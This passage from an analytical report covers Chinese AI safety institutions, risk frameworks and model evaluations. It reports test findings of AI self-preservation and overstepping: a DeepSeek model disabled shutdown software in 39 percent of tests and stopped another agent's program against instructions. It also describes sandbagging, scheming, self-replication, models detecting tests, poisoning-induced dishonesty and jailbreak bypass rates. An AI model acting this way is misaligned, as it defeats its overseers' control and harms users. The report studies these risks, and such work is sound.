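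In 2026 Xi gave the opening speech himself and called for measures to "forestall loss of control", in the translation MIRI quotes. Rebecca Arcesati of the German research institute MERICS, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, considers this his first known reference to losing control of AI specifically. She doubts that it proves concern about alignment, which means making a model's goals match what people intend. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group links the change to the progress of Chinese models, which gives leaders a reason to show foreign audiences that they have the same concerns. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

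Conference attendees also had different impressions. Triolo concluded that foreigners should now take China's safety community seriously. In the same Asia Society report, Alvin Wang Graylin wrote that contacts close to the regulators still understood safety as security and control of information. He found that loss of control was gaining attention at some safety institutes but was largely absent from developers' priorities. The two accounts are reasonably compatible, since Triolo was writing mainly about the institutes.

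The day after Xi's speech, CnAISDA held a closed-door evening meeting on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), a report from Xue's institute, says that more than 70 people took part, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States, South Korea, India and elsewhere, and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao listed misuse, long-term loss of control and "cognitive erosion" as the main risks, and described the Tsinghua team's work on automated testing. The participants also discussed what AI safety research institutions should do, which suggests that the network's role was still open to debate.

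The agenda was serious and the guest list useful, but the report mentions no agreement or joint test. *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026) reports that Xue's institute held its own public forum the same day for more than 300 people, including UN representatives. Tsinghua can evidently attract an international audience without using the network's name.

So far, the record gives more support to the Carnegie authors' doubt that CnAISDA would change domestic policy than to the hope that it would. The network launched abroad, started with an English website and has mostly held meetings with foreigners. In 2026 it promised to advance research on safety evaluation and standards, which would take it beyond diplomacy, but its members were already working on both. Regular testing of Chinese models before release, with some consequence for a model that failed, would be stronger evidence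 of a safety motive.

Chinese experts can join some of the most important international discussions without CnAISDA. Zeng and other Chinese scientists helped oversee the first International AI Safety Report, which appeared before the network's launch in Paris. The contributors to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) include Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, which is not a member of the network. CnAISDA is more useful to a foreign government that wants an officially supported contact and doesn't know which institute to call.

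In 2025 Geopolitechs predicted that a new international organisation would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. That organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, launched in July 2026 with 29 founding signatories, none of them a major Western democracy. Graylin describes its programme as mostly infrastructure and training for developing countries. CnAISDA was still receiving British and American visitors two days after the signing, so for now the two bodies seem to have different audiences.

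### Comparison with the British and American institutes

Britain renamed its AI safety institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both are government bodies with their own staff. The British institute started with about £50 million a year and grew to more than 100 full-time employees.

| | CnAISDA | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI |
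|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | None of its own | Yes, for some models | Yes, for some models |
| Publication | Proposals and reports of meetings | Some test results, testing software | Some test results |
| Independence from ministries | Unclear status, two members under MIIT | Part of government | Part of the Commerce Department |
| Independence from companies | Some members develop large models | Does not sell models | Does not sell models |

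The greatest difference is in testing before release. The British and American institutes have examined models for skills that could help with biological or cyber attacks, and they jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. No part of CnAISDA is known to have a similar right to test models before release or to do so routinely. Triolo found little public evidence that even the Shanghai AI Laboratory could demand unreleased models from Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affected regulators' decisions.

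The British and American institutes have published reports of their joint tests. The British institute also shares its testing software, Inspect, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory has used in its own work. CnAISDA's members publish research too, but the network has no common report that would let readers compare their results. Neither the British nor the American institute publishes everything it learns, so the lack of a published result for a model is not a sign that it passed.

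It is less clear which bodies are more independent. The British and American ones belong to the executive, and a new government can change their priorities. The American body lost its founding director soon after Donald Trump returned to office, and its new name, CAISI, omits the word "safety". A Tsinghua professor may be freer than a civil servant to warn about extinction, but CnAISDA's members have closer ties to the industry they might be asked to judge. The Shanghai AI Laboratory would be testing its competitors, and Yao's undergraduate programme has supplied talent to some of China's leading AI start-ups.

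CAISI's place in the Commerce Department also complicates cooperation with China. In March 2025 the same department put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts American trade with listed organisations and technology transfers to them. The list does not forbid non-commercial contact, but it is unclear what technical work on AI is allowed. An American government scientist would probably need legal advice before comparing testing methods with a researcher at BAAI.

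## The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework is a guide that helps developers find severe risks in a general-purpose model and decide whether to release it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a CnAISDA member, wrote it with Concordia AI. They published version 1.0 in July 2025, at the conference where CAICT presented its revised industry commitments, and version 2.0 in 2026. Unlike those commitments, the framework has red lines. If a model crosses one, its developer should suspend the model's development, deployment or both.

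Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, had suggested red and yellow lines a year earlier as part of his "45-degree law", the idea that a model's safety should improve in proportion to its capabilities. According to Concordia AI, Huo Fupeng of the NDRC, China's planning agency, praised the idea in July 2025 as a leading example of Chinese thinking on frontier safety. His praise raises the laboratory's standing but does not commit the NDRC to any particular red line.

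### The two authors and their funding

Concordia AI classes the Shanghai AI Laboratory as a state-backed laboratory, which sets it apart from the universities and government think tanks in CnAISDA. It is hard for outsiders to establish the size of the laboratory's budget, or how much comes from the city rather than national ministries. The laboratory judges other developers' models and also builds its own, so it could apply the framework to itself. Alongside the framework, it presented SafeWork-R1, a reasoning model trained with an emphasis on safety, and a project on checking AI-written code with mathematical proofs.

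Concordia AI describes itself as an independent social enterprise that does research, organises meetings and offers consulting. Some of its income comes from the companies whose models it examines. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). The two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. These terms remove the most obvious pressure to report favourable results, but a small organisation that hopes for another commission may still be reluctant to embarrass a client. It is unclear how much Concordia AI depends on such work.

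Concordia AI, which co-developed the framework, also publishes a newsletter that is one of the main English-language sources on Chinese AI safety. In the newsletter, Concordia AI calls version 1.0 China's first comprehensive framework for severe risks from general-purpose models.

### Six stages

The framework takes a developer through risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. For the first stage, the laboratory's project page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, groups risks by where the threat comes from:

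- **Misuse:** someone deliberately uses the model to cause harm.
- **Loss of control:** the model undermines human control, or people gradually stop overseeing it.
- **Accidents:** an operator makes a mistake, or the model misjudges a situation, in a setting such as critical infrastructure.
- **Systemic risks:** widespread use of AI clashes with existing social and economic institutions.

The developer then sets red lines and yellow lines. A red line is an outcome that nobody should accept. A yellow line is an early warning, based on a realistic scenario that could lead to that outcome. Setting the lines before testing makes sense, because a company that already had its results would be tempted to put the lines just above them.

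The developer analyzes the deployment environment (where the model will run), the threat source (who or what might cause harm) and the enabling capability (what the model can do), or E-T-C for short. A model that writes working attack code is more dangerous with internet access than on an isolated computer, so two products built on the same model could deserve different ratings.

The table shows how all six stages apply to cyber offence when a developer is about to release a coding model. The details of the case, including the power cut, are illustrations, not the framework's own wording.

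| Stage | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Identification | Considers how criminals might use the model, either as an assistant or to run a whole attack |
| Thresholds | Sets a red line at an attack that cuts off a city's electricity, and a yellow line at the ability to break into a well-defended network unaided |
| Analysis | Checks what tools and internet access the model will have, which groups might use it, and how well it finds and exploits software flaws |
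| Evaluation | Compares the evidence with the lines and puts the model in the green, yellow or red zone |
| Mitigation | Green: releases it normally and keeps monitoring. Yellow: strengthens safeguards and controls access, perhaps by admitting only security firms. Red: suspends development or deployment until the risk is low enough |
| Governance | Gives someone the authority to enforce the decision, and lets outsiders scrutinise it |

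### Testing 18 models in July 2025

Shanghai AI Laboratory published its first application of the framework, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), at the same time as version 1.0. Concordia AI's technical staff contributed to the paper. The researchers tested 18 models, eight from Alibaba and DeepSeek and the rest from American companies and France's Mistral, but none of the laboratory's own.

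| Risk area | What the researchers tested | Zone |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Hacking challenges and attacks without human help | Below the yellow line for every model |
| Biological and chemical risks | Hazardous knowledge, refusals, and finding errors in biological laboratory procedures | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models | Yellow for most models |
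| Strategic deception and scheming | Lying under pressure, and deliberately doing badly in tests | Green for most, yellow for some reasoning models |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Appearing to pursue the developer's goal while secretly pursuing another | Below the yellow line for every model |
| Self-replication | Installing a working copy on another machine without supervision | Green for most, yellow for some reasoning models |
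| Collusion | Several agents cooperating to commit fraud | None assigned |

No model crossed a red line. The researchers did not assign a zone for collusion because they could not judge that risk from a model's capabilities alone. They found that safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion gradually declined in newer models, although every model was still below the yellow line for cyber offence.

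These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, but they show how the laboratory used its zones. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers admitted that they would need more detailed analysis before making a stronger claim. That was more honest than calling the models safe, but a developer waiting to launch would still not know which of the two sets of precautions to follow.

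### The February 2026 update

The laboratory published version 1.5 of its technical report in February 2026. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) covers five of the original seven risk areas and leaves the other two, biological and chemical risks and collusion, for later. It reports tests of 13 models, eight of them Chinese. The new edition adds models from Moonshot, MiniMax, Zhipu, Tencent and ByteDance, drops DeepSeek's, and again includes none from the laboratory itself.

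For **cyber offence**, the researchers added 17 complex scenarios to their test of autonomous attacks, which now has 32 environments. They also gave models "capture the flag" challenges, in which an agent breaks into a system to find hidden text. Models quickly solved easy and medium challenges but consistently failed those that needed extended planning or complex reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code). Agents tended to succeed at the first attempt or not at all, because they rarely recovered from errors.

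The **persuasion** tests measured how far one language model could change another's opinions. Recent reasoning models were much better at this than earlier ones. To study **deception**, the team retrained models on data that included some bad examples. A share of 1 to 5 percent was enough to make a model dishonest in unrelated subjects. This could happen by accident as well as through an attack, since a firm that customises a model on its own records could easily miss one bad example in fifty.

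The team studied **uncontrolled AI research** by testing agents that expand their own memory and tools. Such agents can learn unsafe shortcuts from past tasks or reuse a malicious tool. The researchers observed OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and tentatively concluded that talking to other agents there might not make them less safe. In the new test of **self-replication**, the researchers gave models limited resources and repeatedly threatened to terminate them.

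The February report also tried out remedies, with mixed results:

- **Attack and defence games.** One AI team attacked a system while another repaired it. This raised the success rate of fixing vulnerabilities.
- **Training against manipulation.** It reduced opinion shifts by up to 62.36 percent without harming general abilities.
- **Cleaner training data.** Lowering the share of bad examples made models slightly more honest.
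- **Safety reminders.** Telling agents to behave safely gave only superficial protection, and they continued to exploit flaws in their goals and reuse unsafe tools.

The 62.36 percent figure is the best result rather than the average. The training addresses a model's vulnerability to persuasion, and reducing that vulnerability does not make the model less able to manipulate people.

The overview table in the 2025 report had a column for risk zones. The table in version 1.5 describes the experiments without assigning zones, and the introduction does not assign the 13 models to zones either. The newer report is more informative about what goes wrong with agents, but less useful to a company deciding whether to release a model.

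### Version 2.0 and open weights

Version 2.0 of the framework keeps the six stages and the two kinds of line. Its detailed red lines cover cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Version 1.0 treated self-replication, deception and uncontrolled AI research as separate areas. All three relate to loss of control, so the new grouping is probably simpler for developers to use.

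In November 2026, Concordia AI, which co-wrote version 2.0, and Z.AI, the developer also called Zhipu, published a companion framework for open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) points out that many procedures in version 2.0 assume the developer can restrict access, monitor use or withdraw a release. None of these measures work once people have downloaded the weights. The main framework therefore breaks down after release for the many Chinese developers that publish their weights, when they would most need it.

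The companion keeps version 2.0's red and yellow lines but calls for a wider margin of safety when a developer publishes a model's weights. The developer should act at a lower level of capability because, unlike with a closed model, it can't rely on filters and account checks to reduce some of the danger after launch. Tse and colleagues also add a fourth dimension to the original three, societal resilience, or how well society could withstand the harm. For example, a model that finds flaws in banking software is less dangerous if banks can repair them within a day.

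The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework complicates the usual argument about open models in several ways. Customers can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by retraining it on harmless, commonly used data. On the other hand, the largest models need a lot of computing power and expertise to run or retrain, so for now the risk of misuse comes mostly from well-resourced groups. Open models also help defenders, who can adapt them and use them on their own systems.

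Tse and colleagues leave loss of control and systemic risks out of the companion's list because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes these risks worse than closed release does. They promise to add them if such evidence appears. This omission is the weakest part of the document. If a closed model began copying itself, its developer could shut down the original and cut off customers' access, but nobody can switch off thousands of downloaded copies of an open model. The evidence may be thin because few models have been capable of such behaviour for long, and by the time better evidence appears, the weights of a dangerous model could already be public.

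### From a test score to a line

The framework's red lines describe events in the world, but a laboratory can only measure behaviour in tests, so someone has to decide which score means that a disaster has become realistic. Capture-the-flag challenges are a reasonable proxy for some of the skills a hacker needs, but a model that fails the hardest ones could still be very useful to a criminal who does the planning and uses the model for the rest.

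The tests for uncontrolled AI research match the category's name even less closely. The 2025 test measured whether a model secretly pursued its own goal, and the 2026 additions measured whether agents picked up bad habits. Neither measures whether a model can do AI research well enough to speed up the development of its successor. An honest, obedient model that could replace most of a laboratory's researchers might therefore stay in the green zone.

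Low scores are also weaker evidence of what a model can do than high ones. A model that completes an attack has shown that it can, but a failure may only mean that the testers gave it poor tools or too little time. An attacker can restart an agent many times and correct its mistakes, which would help with the weakness Liu and colleagues observed. Models may also underperform on purpose. The laboratory tests for this, and in 2025 it put some reasoning models in the yellow zone for deception and scheming, so a developer should be slow to trust those models' low scores on cyber offence.

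Test results also go out of date quickly. The February 2026 report covers models available by the end of January. That August, Concordia AI reported that several models had crossed a key threshold on its own monitoring platform (discussed in a later section).

It is even less clear who must act when a model crosses a risk threshold. Most of the 18 models tested in 2025 were in the yellow zone for persuasion, which calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. But 13 of the 18 had open weights that were already available for download. The laboratory could publish its findings, but the developers did not have to act on them.

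A developer that adopts the framework would have more control over an unreleased model, but it would also be judging its own product and choosing both the tests and the scores that count. Brian Tse, Concordia AI's chief executive, contributed to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which examines such difficulties across the field. The paper separates questions on which experts have not reached a consensus from cases where they agree but practice falls short. The right score for a yellow line is mostly a question of the first kind, and more research should help answer it. If a company releases a model it knows is dangerous, that is a failure of practice and a matter for regulators.

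### Who uses the framework

Three of the companion's eight contributors work at Z.AI, which is the best evidence that the framework has influenced a commercial developer. Their contribution does not commit Z.AI to following the guide, however. The companion is an invitation to build on the work, and Tse and colleagues say it offers no definitive answers. DeepSeek also draws on the framework's red lines in its policy on systemic risk, which is discussed in a later section.

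Other claims of adoption are harder to assess. Zhou's web page at Tsinghua University lists the first technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025), as adopted by international AI safety institutions, but doesn't name them. An institution might have borrowed a test, cited the report or used the zones in its own decisions, and only the last would be adoption in a strong sense.

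The framework is also missing from an undated list by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* names twelve developers with published policies, including companies in South Korea and the United Arab Emirates but none in China. METR may have compiled the list too early or overlooked the framework. Leaving it out would also be fair, because the laboratory wrote it as guidance for developers in general, whereas the listed companies wrote policies for themselves.

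The influence on official documents is easier to see in the people involved than in citations. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the laboratory, wrote a commentary on TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 for the CAC's website. China Daily reports that he called the framework's focus on keeping technology under human control a "major leap". Zhou chairs TC260's AI safety working group. The regulator and the standards committee clearly listen to the laboratory, but they have not necessarily accepted its lines. The grading principles in TC260's framework have no equivalent of the yellow and red zones. Tse and colleagues in turn cite TC260's advice on open-source models in support of the companion.

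Chinese law does not require developers to use the laboratory's framework, and the CAC's filing tests do not include its red lines. A developer that published the weights of a model it had classified as red-zone would be ignoring the framework's call to suspend the model, but would not face a legal penalty for that alone. Zhou's working group could propose a national standard based on the zones, but it would first need to agree on the scores that separate them, which the laboratory's own researchers could not do for biological and chemical risks in 2025.

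## Who tests Chinese models and which results are published

Chinese developers publish few safety results themselves. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the firm could match a published safety result to only 31 models, nine of which had results available by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813. The 857 models probably include many minor variants that a company would not test separately, and companies may have run tests they did not publish. Still, anyone comparing Chinese models has to rely mostly on tests by other organisations, whose interests vary.

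| Tester | Tie to a government | Interest in the result | Names the models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Institute under MIIT | Needs companies to keep taking part | Rarely |
| National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre | Led by MIIT | Its ministry wants the industry to grow | Test still in development in July 2026 |
| Concordia AI | Independent social enterprise | Some developers are paying clients | Yes |
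| Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group | None known | Gains attention from striking findings | Yes |
| CAISI | Part of the US Commerce Department | Has a mandate to support American AI | Yes |
| Anthropic | Private American developer | Competes with the models it tests | Yes |

The CAC also tests chatbots before it clears them, but it keeps those results private.

### CAICT's tests

CAICT launched its AI safety benchmark in April 2024 and finds participants through the AIIA, the industry alliance it runs. For the 2026 round, it invited companies to register their products, scheduled the tests for June and July, and promised to issue certificates and publicise the results. The year before, ChinAI compared three Chinese safety evaluations and found that CAICT's was updated most regularly, partly because the alliance brings in companies.

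The certificates skew the published record toward good results, because a company that does well can show its certificate to customers, while one that does badly may appear only in an anonymous total.

The most detailed results so far come from 15 open-source coding models, which CAICT reported on in July 2025 and covered in full that November. Nine were Alibaba's, four were Zhipu's and two were DeepSeek's. CAICT rated one a "controllable" risk, three low, nine medium and two high. Concordia AI describes three kinds of task:

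- **Text to code.** The user describes a program and the model writes it. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of outputs could do real harm without any changes. Against advanced prompt attacks, which disguise a harmful request, the models refused less than 40 percent of the time.
- **Code to code.** The model rewrites an existing program. It resisted malicious rewriting in only 53.7 percent of cases.
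- **Code to text.** The model explains what a program does. CAICT found errors here too but considered misuse less likely.

These are serious findings for an institute whose parent ministry promotes the industry. But the overall ratings would be of little use to a bank choosing a coding model, because they don't show which two models were high-risk. The two could be both of DeepSeek's or two of Alibaba's nine, and any of the three companies could tell the bank that neither was its own.

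Another result from the same CAICT report is even harder to use because the starting rate is missing. An unnamed Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content at a rate 200 percent higher under attacks that coaxed it into misbehaving. The rate tripled, but a rise from 1 to 3 percent would be much less worrying than one from 20 to 60 percent.

CAICT does occasionally name models. With the financial technology company Ant Group, it tested DeepSeek's R1 and found that 6 percent of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. CAICT called this a new type of content security risk. A filter that checks only the final answer could miss sensitive content in the reasoning. Peking University researchers also named R1 when they reported that a short prompt about the distance between two paths in a tree could make it reason endlessly, which could waste a great deal of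 a provider's computing power.

CAICT's published tests became narrower during 2025, when they covered only hallucinations and coding models. Then, on 10 February 2026, it released version 2.0 of its benchmark. The original covered harmful content, resistance to attacks and safety in applications. Concordia AI reports three additions:

- Frontier safety, which includes deception, loss of control, self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields
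- Safety in particular sectors, such as energy, finance and transport
- The safety of agents and the platforms that run them

CAICT's first results of 2026 covered agents that run on users' own devices, and it again withheld the names. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many failed to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks reliably. For example, a phone assistant might decline to write an insult but still follow an instruction to delete somebody's files.

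The tests announced for the first half of 2026, which included coding models, smartphones and development platforms, covered only part of the new benchmark. CAICT had set no date for testing the full range of frontier risks. Its priorities may explain the delay. The November 2025 report ranked loss of control fairly low and left out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, despite the earlier warning from CAICT's president. The report also said that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with the country's laws, policies and values.

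### The state-led benchmark of July 2026

Five months after CAICT updated its benchmark, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which is under the same ministry, began building its own. On 13 July 2026 it invited companies and experts to help, arguing that existing frameworks did not meet complex governance needs and industry required a standard testing platform. Applications were due the next day, according to Chen. The short deadline probably favoured organisations already in contact with the centre.

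The benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Testers will combine human oversight with stress tests and automated fuzzing, which feeds a system large numbers of unusual inputs to find ones that make it fail. They will look for hallucinations, data leaks and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

The centre plans for its new benchmark to cover 31 risks in five categories. GB/T 45654, the national standard behind the filing tests, also has 31 risks in five categories, so the lists are probably the same or very similar. If so, the benchmark could give companies a common way to prepare for filing, which would be better than each company writing its own questions. But it would also have the standard's gaps on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

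Companies that help build the benchmark may later have to put their own models through it. They know their models' weaknesses better than the ministry does, so their advice could make the tests more realistic, but they also have an interest in leaving out questions their products would fail. Publishing the contributors' names and the reasons for rejecting proposed tests would help outsiders judge whether the companies' involvement did more to improve the tests or to weaken them. The centre's notice, as Chen reports it, includes no commitment to publish either, and it is unclear from the notice whether the public will see scores for individual models.

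### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025 to track whether the industry is getting safer, which is hard to judge from a one-off test. The platform compares models from 15 developers on cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

Each model gets a risk index in each area, which reflects both its dangerous capabilities and its safeguards. A simplified example shows how the two interact. Suppose testers score three models' hacking skills out of 100, then multiply each score by the share of harmful requests the model answers. (This is an illustration and not Concordia AI's formula.)

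| Model, in order of release | Hacking skill | Harmful requests answered | Index | Highest index so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 50% | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 80 | 25% | 20 | 30 |
| Third | 80 | 50% | 40 | 40 |

The second model is better at hacking than the first but has a lower index because it refuses more often. The third is as good at hacking as the second but has weaker safeguards, so its index is the highest so far. The last column has risen by one-third, even though the second model was safer than the first.

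Concordia AI's main early figures used a running maximum like the one in the last column. In the year before the platform's first findings, the highest index rose 31 percent for cyber offence, 38 percent for biological risks, 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. These figures cover the riskiest models and don't show how the typical model changed. The indices for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families stayed low in all four areas. Those for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax peaked early and then declined.

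A Chinese organisation gave two American model families some of the best results, which is modest evidence against national bias. Commercial pressure is a separate concern, because DeepSeek later commissioned an assessment from Concordia AI.

In late May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. This difference makes sense because developers know how to train a model to refuse requests for malware and can count the refusals, but they have no equally routine way to make an agent honest when nobody is checking its work.

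Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference on 19 July. On 12 August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. If Concordia AI changed the tests or scoring in the new version, that may explain some of the increase, so comparing the new indices directly with those from May would be risky. The safest check would be to run older models through the new version. But the increase is probably at least partly real, because government testers also found large gains in Chinese models' hacking skills that summer.

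### Fangcun AI's tests of DeepSeek

Fangcun AI, whose core members come from Tsinghua University, published tests of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) calls the work an unusual public assessment of a Chinese model by a Chinese group. Fangcun AI ran 34 evaluations of how an agent built on the model behaves, including whether it exceeds a user's instructions or evades oversight.

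The model did better than earlier V4 versions in several tests, including scenarios about blackmail and access to dangerous tools. When warned only that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests. When the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2 percent. A company running the model could therefore reduce the danger by adding one sentence to its instructions, but many companies would not know to do this.

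The model did not always follow instructions. In one long task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although the testers had told it not to interfere. On a shared company server, this could cause a colleague to lose work overnight.

Fangcun AI used DeepSeek's paid public API from 4 to 25 October and received no money, free computing resources or special access from the company. The model came out only on 17 October, so the group presumably tested earlier versions before then. Because Fangcun AI worked without DeepSeek's support, DeepSeek could not choose the tests or withhold the findings. But Fangcun AI could not examine anything DeepSeek had not released, such as internal test versions or monitoring records.

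The group warned that the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested. If it behaves better when it detects a test, the 39 percent figure may understate how often it interferes with shutdown in ordinary use. The figure could also be too high if the model treated the shutdown warning as part of a puzzle. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The company could help settle the question by publishing how often its models interfere with shutdown in real use.

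### American and British evaluations

CAISI, the American government's testing centre, has published named results for Chinese models since September 2025. Its first evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. It also described the security flaws and censorship in DeepSeek's models as possible risks to American national security.

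By 2026 the findings were more mixed. In May, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, whereas DeepSeek's own figures put it about two months behind. On a set of difficult hacking challenges, V4 Pro scored 32 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent. CAISI's estimate is more credible than DeepSeek's because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and some were private, so developers could not have trained their models on those answers. CAISI also found that V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, a result it would be unlikely to invent if it wanted to help American companies.

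CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that the model, from Z.ai (Zhipu), was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It refused most requests that had an openly malicious purpose, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on browser software. Its safeguards apparently responded more to the stated purpose than to the work requested, so a criminal might only need to leave the purpose out. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than the American ones.

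CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers from downloaded weights, but tested the American models' safeguards with their providers' filters on. This comparison is fair for judging which model a criminal could misuse most easily, since anyone who downloads the weights gets them without the filters. It is less fair to Z.ai's hosted service, which may block more requests, and CAISI acknowledges that testing through that service could give different results.

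In the same month, CAISI and its British counterpart examined Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, a few days before the planned release of its weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with other models in two tests:

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most cyber-capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |
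| Software flaws, out of 41, that it turned into full control of the program | 0 | Not stated | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 completed the network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result applies mainly to small, poorly protected organisations. An attacker could still make repeated attempts against one or more such targets. The model's safeguards did not block any of the test attempts. The testers called their assessment preliminary and ran only some of their usual tests because of how they had to host the model.

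Small gaps between scores deserve caution because differences in setup can evidently move a result by a few points. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent on a public test of building attacks in CAISI's report and 24 percent on the same test in the joint assessment six days later. UK AISI has also run its own cyber tests on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which gives readers a further check on CAISI's conclusions.

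On 17 September CAISI reported that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, was the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. Anthropic published its own tests twelve days later in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Using simple techniques, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. These results favour both Anthropic's product and its policy, because it sells Claude and had limited who could use its own strongest hacking model. CAISI's assessment supports the paper's claim about GLM-5.3's skills, but the claim about its safeguards needs a separate check, partly because CAISI had found the previous model moderately resistant to publicly known jailbreaks.

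CAISI has its own stake in these comparisons. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after the Trump administration's term for AI. Its duties include assessing "adversary" systems and ensuring American dominance of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. These duties give it a reason to look hard for faults in Chinese models and to choose headlines that favour American ones. Readers can correct for some of this possible bias because its report on GLM-5.2 gives scores, error margins and a detailed description of the test setup. The model's weights are also public, so a Chinese laboratory could repeat many of the tests and publish a rebuttal.

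### What anonymity buys and costs

Withholding names probably helps CAICT recruit companies. It needs the owner's cooperation to test an unreleased phone assistant or a company's development platform, and a manager is more likely to agree if a bad score will not be published under the company's name. But the need for cooperation does not explain the anonymous results for the 15 coding models. All were open source, so CAICT could have tested them without asking anyone.

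A better defence of leaving models unnamed in those tests is that it may let CAICT report results more candidly. CAICT might not have published that a third of attempts produced working attack code if each figure had embarrassed a particular company and, indirectly, the ministry. But the Shanghai AI Laboratory is also state-backed and names the models in its risk reports, so government ties alone do not force a tester to hide names. The laboratory may find it easier to name models because it does not run an industry alliance whose members it has to keep happy.

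Without the models' names, customers cannot avoid the two high-risk coding models, and researchers cannot check CAICT's ratings or find out whether the same models improved a year later. The developer of the one model with a "controllable" risk also gets no public credit, so it has less reason to spend money on safety next time.

CAICT, an MIIT institute, holds the full results, and each company presumably sees its own. MIIT could probably request the full results, but no known published rule requires CAICT to send a bad result to the CAC, which could act on it. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan has said that Chinese rules do not require regular red-teaming of frontier models. In an interview that ChinAI summarises, she said they rely mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and "timely reporting to the government". The public cannot tell whether a high-risk rating leads a company to fix its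 model quietly or to do nothing.

Software security offers a compromise. Researchers who find a flaw often warn the maker privately, allow time for a repair and then publish the details. CAICT has done this kind of work with two universities, disclosing a flaw in the OpenClaw agent and providing a patch. It could give model developers a similar grace period before naming them. This works less well for open-weight models, because people who have already downloaded one would need its name as soon as possible to stop using it or add their own safeguards.

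## DeepSeek's systemic risk policy

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company behind the V4 models, published a 12-page summary of how it decides whether a new model is safe to release. The policy deals with systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from a general-purpose model, and sets stricter conditions for publishing a model's weights than for running it on DeepSeek's own servers. The industry alliance's commitments had let each company decide which measures were "appropriate" for open releases, and DeepSeek has now explained which ones it considers appropriate for its own.

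### What DeepSeek disclosed in 2025

In September 2025 DeepSeek published a document for users on how its models work and how it trains them. It presented the document as a way to protect users' "right to know and control". Chow reports in *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* that the document warned of hallucination and abuse, and that it appeared while Beijing was tightening its oversight of the industry. DeepSeek may have had little choice about disclosing some of this information, since China's generative AI standard calls for summary information about the models behind a service.

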